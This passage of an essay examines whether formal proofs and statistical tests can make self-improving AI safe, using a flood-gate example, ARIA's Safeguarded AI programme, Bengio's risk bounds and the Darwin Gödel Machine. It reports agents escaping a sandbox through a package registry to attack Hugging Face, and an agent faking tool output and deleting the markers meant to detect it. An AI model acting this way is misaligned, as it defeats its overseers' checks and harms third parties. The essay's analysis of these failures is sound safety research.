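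Assuming the worst about people doesn't work for messages that tell anglers to leave the bank. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model should list a person's possible behaviours instead of predicting one, and that the proof must hold for all of them. A complete list would include an angler who reads every message and stays, so the model can't be used to prove that any message will clear the bank.

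The designers could rule out the stubborn angler by assuming, for example, that anybody who receives three warnings will leave. They might support this with records of past evacuations, but those records show how people responded to messages written by other people. A successor that searches through thousands of wordings for the most persuasive one will probably choose something unlike any of them, so the old evidence applies less as the successor gets better at persuasion.

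Specifying what the messages may do is also hard. The program could clear the bank by falsely claiming that the wall had cracked. Even if the designers banned false statements, it could still mislead people with true ones. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar case, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. A proof would need a very detailed model of the world, because the same advice helps one person and harms another. The designers could instead forbid only advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to find out what a neural network believes.

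The designers can get a proof if they change the requirement so that the gate stays locked until a warden confirms that the bank is empty. Then "no large release while anyone is on the bank" holds however people respond to the messages, and the only premise about people is that the warden counts correctly. But if one angler refuses to move during a storm, the gate stays shut and water flows over the wall. The designers can prove that the program prevents both overflow and large releases onto an occupied bank only if it has a safe action available whatever people do, such as opening a second outlet into an empty valley.

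### Which tasks are narrow enough

Much of the argument is about principle, where the two sides agree more than they seem to. In *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, a message to an online group, Omohundro (2024) complained of widespread misunderstanding about how fundamental physics and experiments combine to produce engineering models. The mathematician Jobst Heitzig replied that people can prove things only about a formal model, and that since every model is wrong to some extent, it is unclear what the apparent guarantee guarantees. Heitzig also doubted that probabilities suit human behaviour or unique disasters, and suggested planning for the worst case instead.

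Dalrymple and colleagues define safety only relative to a world model, and they accept that the model's assumptions could be wrong. Tegmark and Omohundro are less careful when they write that "the only absolutely trustable information comes from mathematical proof". That may be true of a theorem about a wall, but the wall can still fall over if the theorem's premises about it are false.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, objects that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort asking directly what might go wrong, and thinks that what the proposal requires on DNA would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

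Reducing a safety question to premises about the physical world is useful if the premises are easier to check than the original question. Whether the program will ever flood the valley depends on endless combinations of readings and decisions. The proof reduces this to a few questions, such as how fast the water can rise, which a hydrologist can study with instruments and records. For the safety of an arbitrary DNA sequence, the reduction achieves almost nothing, because a model that reliably predicted harm to humans would already answer the question. It also achieves little for the messages to the anglers, since the premise that people will leave is nearly the same as the conclusion.

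So the disagreement is about which tasks resemble the wall. In the most promising ones, people can define the harm in terms of things they can measure, and the system remains useful even under cautious assumptions about everything else. Dalrymple and colleagues' modest examples, such as computers that nobody can log in to without a password or AI chips that work only in one place, mostly fit this description. A proof about such a chip still needs a premise about its location signal, which somebody might fake. Their grander examples, such as a system that stabilises the climate without damaging ecosystems, don't fit.

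The main public attempt to put these ideas into practice has moved towards the narrower tasks. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme under Dalrymple to demonstrate AI with quantitative guarantees in physical settings. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the £59 million programme cancelled a planned second round of projects that combine software with physical processes, and now supports eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The first-round projects continue to their planned end, and one team has built models of pharmaceutical supply chains after interviewing more than 80 people who work in them.

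In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme changed because general AI models were improving faster than expected, so it needed results sooner, and because software gives faster feedback than physical systems. ARIA doesn't present the change as a defeat for physical guarantees, so it is weak evidence that the critics were right. However, the programme will now test their claims less than it would have.

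Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, still lists water systems, power grids and medical devices among possible later applications. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan published in May 2026, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. Ammann also says it is an open problem how outsiders can know that a proof is about the system in front of them. For models of epidemics or the climate, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. Such a check could expose contradictions between experts' assumptions, but consistent premises can still be false, as they were at the reservoir.

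## How much confidence uncertain premises leave

Suppose the reservoir's engineers have a safety proof that a checker has accepted, and some doubt about each of its premises. They can turn those doubts into a limit on the chance of failure. The theorem shows that nothing goes wrong if every premise is true, so harm can occur only if at least one premise is false. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances:

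P(failure) ≤ P(premise 1 is false) + … + P(premise n is false)

With some invented figures for one year, the sum looks like this:

| Premise | How it could be false | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | It accepted an invalid proof | 0.01% |
| Specification | Water below 10 m does serious harm | 1% |
| Hardware | A memory fault changes the threshold | 0.1% |
| Inflow | More than 2 m arrives in an hour | 2% |
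| Sum | | 3.11% |

The chance that at least one fault occurs is at most 3.11%, whether or not the faults are independent. If they are independent, it is 3.09%. If they tend to occur together, perhaps because the worst storms also damage the computer, it could be as low as 2%. The chance of harm may be lower still, since a false premise is often harmless. For example, an hour with 2.5 m of inflow exceeds the 2 m limit, but with a threshold of 7 m the wall still holds.

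Halving the chance of excessive inflow would lower the sum more than a perfect checker would, to 2.11% rather than 3.10%.

However, the sum covers only the premises on the list. The list needs separate entries for the consistency of the logic and for the reasoning of any successor that acts on its own proofs. Lean can list the axioms that a theorem uses, but no program can list the physical assumptions that nobody wrote down, such as the assumption that no water seeps under the wall. A careful engineer would add an entry for anything overlooked, though its size is hard to estimate.

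The inflow and hardware entries grow with time and could reach 20% and 1% over ten years. The other two stay the same if they concern facts that don't change, such as whether the checker was right to accept this proof. The ten-year limit is then 22.01%.

The risk from rewrites adds up in the same way. If the program rewrites itself 50 times, and each rewrite has a 0.1% chance of introducing a new false premise, perhaps about a new sensor or software library, the new premises add at most 5% to the total. Premises that every version shares still count only once. After 1,000 such rewrites, the sum reaches 100% and no longer gives a useful limit on the risk.

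### When a search chooses the successor

Suppose a program generates 1,000 candidate successors. Ten are safe and have proofs that use only true premises. The other 990 are unsafe, but one false premise allows "proofs" of safety for 1% of them, or about 10. A proof checker would then approve about 20 candidates, about half of them unsafe.

Only one unsafe candidate in a hundred is approved, but there are 99 times as many unsafe candidates as safe ones. If 500 of the 1,000 were safe and provable, only about 1% of the approved candidates would be unsafe. If the program instead generated 10,000 candidates and still only 10 were safe, 91% of the approved candidates would be unsafe. The installed candidate is probably even more likely to be unsafe if the program chooses whichever approved candidate stores the most water, because a candidate that ignores a real danger can store more.

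The one-half figure is consistent with the sum because it assumes that the premise is false. If the chance of that is 2%, the overall chance of installing an unsafe successor is about 1%, which is within the 2% that the sum allows. But a search can make the entries in the sum too low. A 0.01% chance that the checker wrongly accepts a typical proof becomes as much as 10% if the program submits 1,000 proofs and needs only one to be accepted. The premise should therefore be that the checker rejects every invalid proof the search could produce, which is harder to be sure of.

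Premises that seem safe in ordinary use can also fail when capable systems look for weaknesses. In July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model were doing hacking exercises in an isolated environment, with the usual safeguards off. OpenAI had tested the isolation, but the agents got out through the registry that supplied software packages, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Kang and Kim explain that the tests treated the registry only as a way to fetch packages, but agents could also make the real registry send requests to other servers. A valid proof about the environment as tested would not have prevented the escape.

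Random error in test scores acts much like a false premise. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) studied AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory and workflows. When the agents kept every change that raised their score on a validation set, on average 45.59% of those changes brought no improvement on separate test questions. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) argues that a better validation score is enough only if the range of candidates an agent can reach stays limited relative to the data.

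### Where the probabilities could come from

Repeated trials are the simplest source of probabilities for the premises. Engineers can test thousands of copies of a chip, but weather records are short. Fifty years without an hour above 2 m would not justify the 2% in the table, because such a record would occur about one time in twenty even if the true chance were 5.8% a year. Ruling out anything above 2% with the same confidence would take 149 such years, and would also require assuming that the years are independent and the climate isn't changing. The specification has no obvious trials. An engineer could count how many earlier specifications missed something important, but would have to assume that the new one resembles them.

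Another approach is to start with a list of theories about the world, give each a weight, and adjust the weights as data comes in. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use this to put an upper limit on the risk of a single action. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A vote could go wrong because the correct member may be in the minority. But the most pessimistic member's estimate of the risk is always at least as high as the correct member's, so the committee can safely use it as an upper limit.

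Some theories are much less plausible than others, so Bengio and colleagues rank them by weight and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. They then use the highest risk that any remaining theory gives. They prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds this figure.

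Suppose the gate program began with three equally weighted theories about storms, and the data has changed the weights as follows:

| Theory | Weight now | Chance of a flood if the gate stays shut tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Mild storms | 70% | 0.1% |
| Moderate storms | 25% | 1% |
| Severe storms | 5% | 20% |

The weighted average risk is 1.32%. If α is 0.1, the program drops the severe theory, because its weight is less than a tenth of the total, and uses a risk of 1%. But for 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and α must be below 0.05 × ⅓, or about 0.017. The program then keeps the severe theory and has to use a risk of 20%. If its limit is 2%, it opens the gate, although it could have kept the gate shut if it had used the average.

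This guarantee holds from the start, unlike those for logical induction, which hold only in the limit. Its main assumption is that the true theory is on the list. If wind can tilt the water but all three theories treat it as flat, none of them is true and the theorem doesn't apply. A longer list is more likely to include the true theory, but each theory then starts with less weight. The designer therefore has to choose a smaller α, which keeps more of the pessimistic theories.

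Bengio and colleagues found this drawback in a simulated game. A program chose repeatedly among ten options, each with a random reward, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. With a very small α, the program rejected almost every option, so it rarely exploded but also earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few options and often exploded. With values in between, the method did about as well as using the average risk. Small risks also accumulated, since a 10% risk on each of 25 moves gives about a 93% chance of an explosion.

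The method can't correct a faulty record of harm either. While the gauge works, "the water is above 10 m" and "the gauge reads above 10 m" fit the data equally well. If the gauge sticks at 6 m during a flood, the second fits the data better, although it is wrong. Bengio and colleagues suggest counting tampering with the record as a harm, so that a cautious program would avoid even the first instance of it. They leave open how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the program that estimates the risk.

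Engineers can also monitor a premise while the system runs, as with the river meter that opens the gate when inflow is too high. If the meter and gate fail to prevent a flood in 1 of every 20 storms that exceed the 2 m limit, the inflow entry falls from 2% to 0.1%, and the sum falls from 3.11% to 1.21%. Engineers would have to measure that failure rate in severe storms, which may wash the meter away. Most of the remaining 1.21% comes from the specification, which no meter can monitor.

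### Learning the premises and proving from them

*Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines monitoring with proof. The system plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must discover. An AI model tries some moves and writes its guesses about the rules as short programs. After each batch of moves, software checks every guess against every move so far, and the model can't continue until it has corrected or withdrawn any guess that fails. The model then merges related rules, translates them into Lean, and proves what can and can't happen in the game.

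To prove that a level is impossible, the system has to rule out every sequence of moves, much as a safety proof has to rule out every route to a flood. It looks for a function V that satisfies two conditions:

- V(w) ≤ cost of the move + V(w′), for every permitted move from a state w to a state w′.
- V(w) ≤ 0 if w is a winning state.

Adding up the first condition along any winning route shows that the route costs at least V(start), so the level is impossible if the player's budget is less than V(start).

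The researchers built two impossible levels. One needed at least 19 units to win and had a budget of 18, and the other needed at least 36 and had a budget of 35. The system attempted each level three times, and in all six runs it produced a valid Lean proof that the level was impossible. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, working with ordinary coding tools, produced no proofs in twelve runs.

Two of the six proofs gave the wrong minimum cost, 20 instead of 19 and 47 instead of 36. In both cases the learned rules left out something the game allows. One set didn't include the fact that a block collects fuel by growing over it, and the other treated a shot as out of range when terrain had stopped it. The levels were impossible anyway, so the conclusions happened to be true. But if the budget on the harder level had been 40, the same rules would have "proved" that a winnable level was impossible,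 and the equivalent mistake at the reservoir would be a proof that a dangerous successor is safe.

Pan and colleagues then told the system only that a lower-cost win existed. Within four more attempts at each level, it corrected the two rules and proved the right minimum costs. Someone could give the reservoir's designers a similar hint only if that person already had a better model or had seen a flood.

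A correct answer didn't guarantee correct premises either. One run found the right minimum of 19, but its model let the block collect fuel where the game doesn't. A check against the game's own code revealed the error, and the proof didn't carry over to the real game. The proofs from the other five runs did carry over, though some needed repairs or additions.

The proofs also helped to locate false premises. The researchers put one wrong rule into a good model and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to find a move that the model got wrong. It succeeded in 17 of 63 runs, and in 32 when it also had a list of the rules the proof used. Telling it exactly which rule was wrong raised this only to 35. The learned rules could also be used to detect changes in the world. When the researchers changed what a click does in another game, the old rules conflicted with all 4,031 moves they tested.

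The games are much easier to learn than a valley. They are deterministic, they show the result of each move immediately, and the player can lose a level without harming anyone. A gate program can't find out how much inflow the wall withstands by trying different amounts.

### Testing instead of proving

*Goedel Machines* acknowledges that a machine that requires proof has to ignore useful changes it can't prove are useful. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system, so their machine makes the change and tests the result.

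The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, made of an AI model and the software that gives it tools. In each round it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent reads the logs of its past attempts, proposes a new feature and edits its own code. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it is worse than its parent. Each new agent first attempts 10 programming tasks, and the more promising ones attempt up to 200.

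After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on the SWE-bench programming test and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a test in several programming languages. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have ended that lineage early. Keeping lower-scoring agents helps in a search for more capable ones, but it would be dangerous if a worse agent could flood a valley. Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in an isolated environment with a time limit.

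The agents also cheated on a test. Claude sometimes wrote out the results of a software tool without having run it, and Zhang and colleagues set the machine to fix this. They had the agent's software add markers whenever it really used a tool, so markers in Claude's own text meant that Claude was faking the output. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 through real improvements. Another scored a perfect 2 after two modifications by deleting the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change them. Claude could still fake the output, but the test could no longer detect it. This kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see the code that calculated the score.

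The Darwin Gödel Machine can't edit the procedure that chooses parents and maintains the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. This gives them more room to improve, but makes it more important to keep them from changing the test. Rising scores also don't show why a system improved. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) notes that published gains for such systems don't show whether any single edit addressed the failure that prompted it.

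Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test that has a fixed error budget. Before each test, the system freezes the candidate and sets aside part of the budget. It then compares the candidate with the current version on fresh examples, and accepts it only if the evidence is strong enough to keep the chance of a wrong acceptance within that share. With a total budget of 5%, the kth test can have 5%/(k(k + 1)), which gives 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on. These shares never add up to more than 5%, so, as with the reservoir's premises, adding the chances of error shows that the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5%, even if the tests are not independent.

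One experiment compared tests for accepting changes to the settings of a program that calculates integrals, where the quality of each setting was known. In 2,000 runs of 40 rounds, 76.5% of the runs that used a quick test accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement. No run with a statistical test did, but that test needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations. A simpler rule that allowed a 5% error rate on every test also made no mistakes and needed slightly fewer evaluations than the statistical test. When the integrals had to be more accurate, even the quick test made no mistakes.

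A strict limit can also stop improvement almost completely. When Gao and colleagues tried two versions of this method on their agents, one accepted nothing and the other accepted three changes in 900 rounds. Their own method, TRUST, limits the expected proportion of accepted changes that make the agent worse by more than a set margin. They chose a limit of 30% and a margin of 10 percentage points. Only 2.78% of accepted changes were not improvements, which is far below the limit. The guarantee assumes that reusing validation questions inflates the scores by no more than a certain amount, which Gao and colleagues don't know how to determine from data.

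The agents that kept every apparent improvement ended up doing nearly as well, gaining 23.6 percentage points on average compared with 24.8 for TRUST. They improved quickly at first, but in an average run the score later fell about 5 points below an earlier peak. Such a drop only lowers a score on a benchmark, but one bad change at the reservoir could flood the valley.

All these tests compare average scores, which can hide a rare disaster such as a once-a-century flood. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't limit catastrophic losses or correct a badly chosen objective. The guarantee also requires an evaluator that the candidate can't alter, much as a safety proof requires a checker that the successor can't replace.

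A designer can use both methods, proving that the successor never lets the water exceed 10 m and testing statistically whether it stores more water than the old program. If the test is wrong, the town loses some water. The chance of a flood still depends on the premises of the proof.
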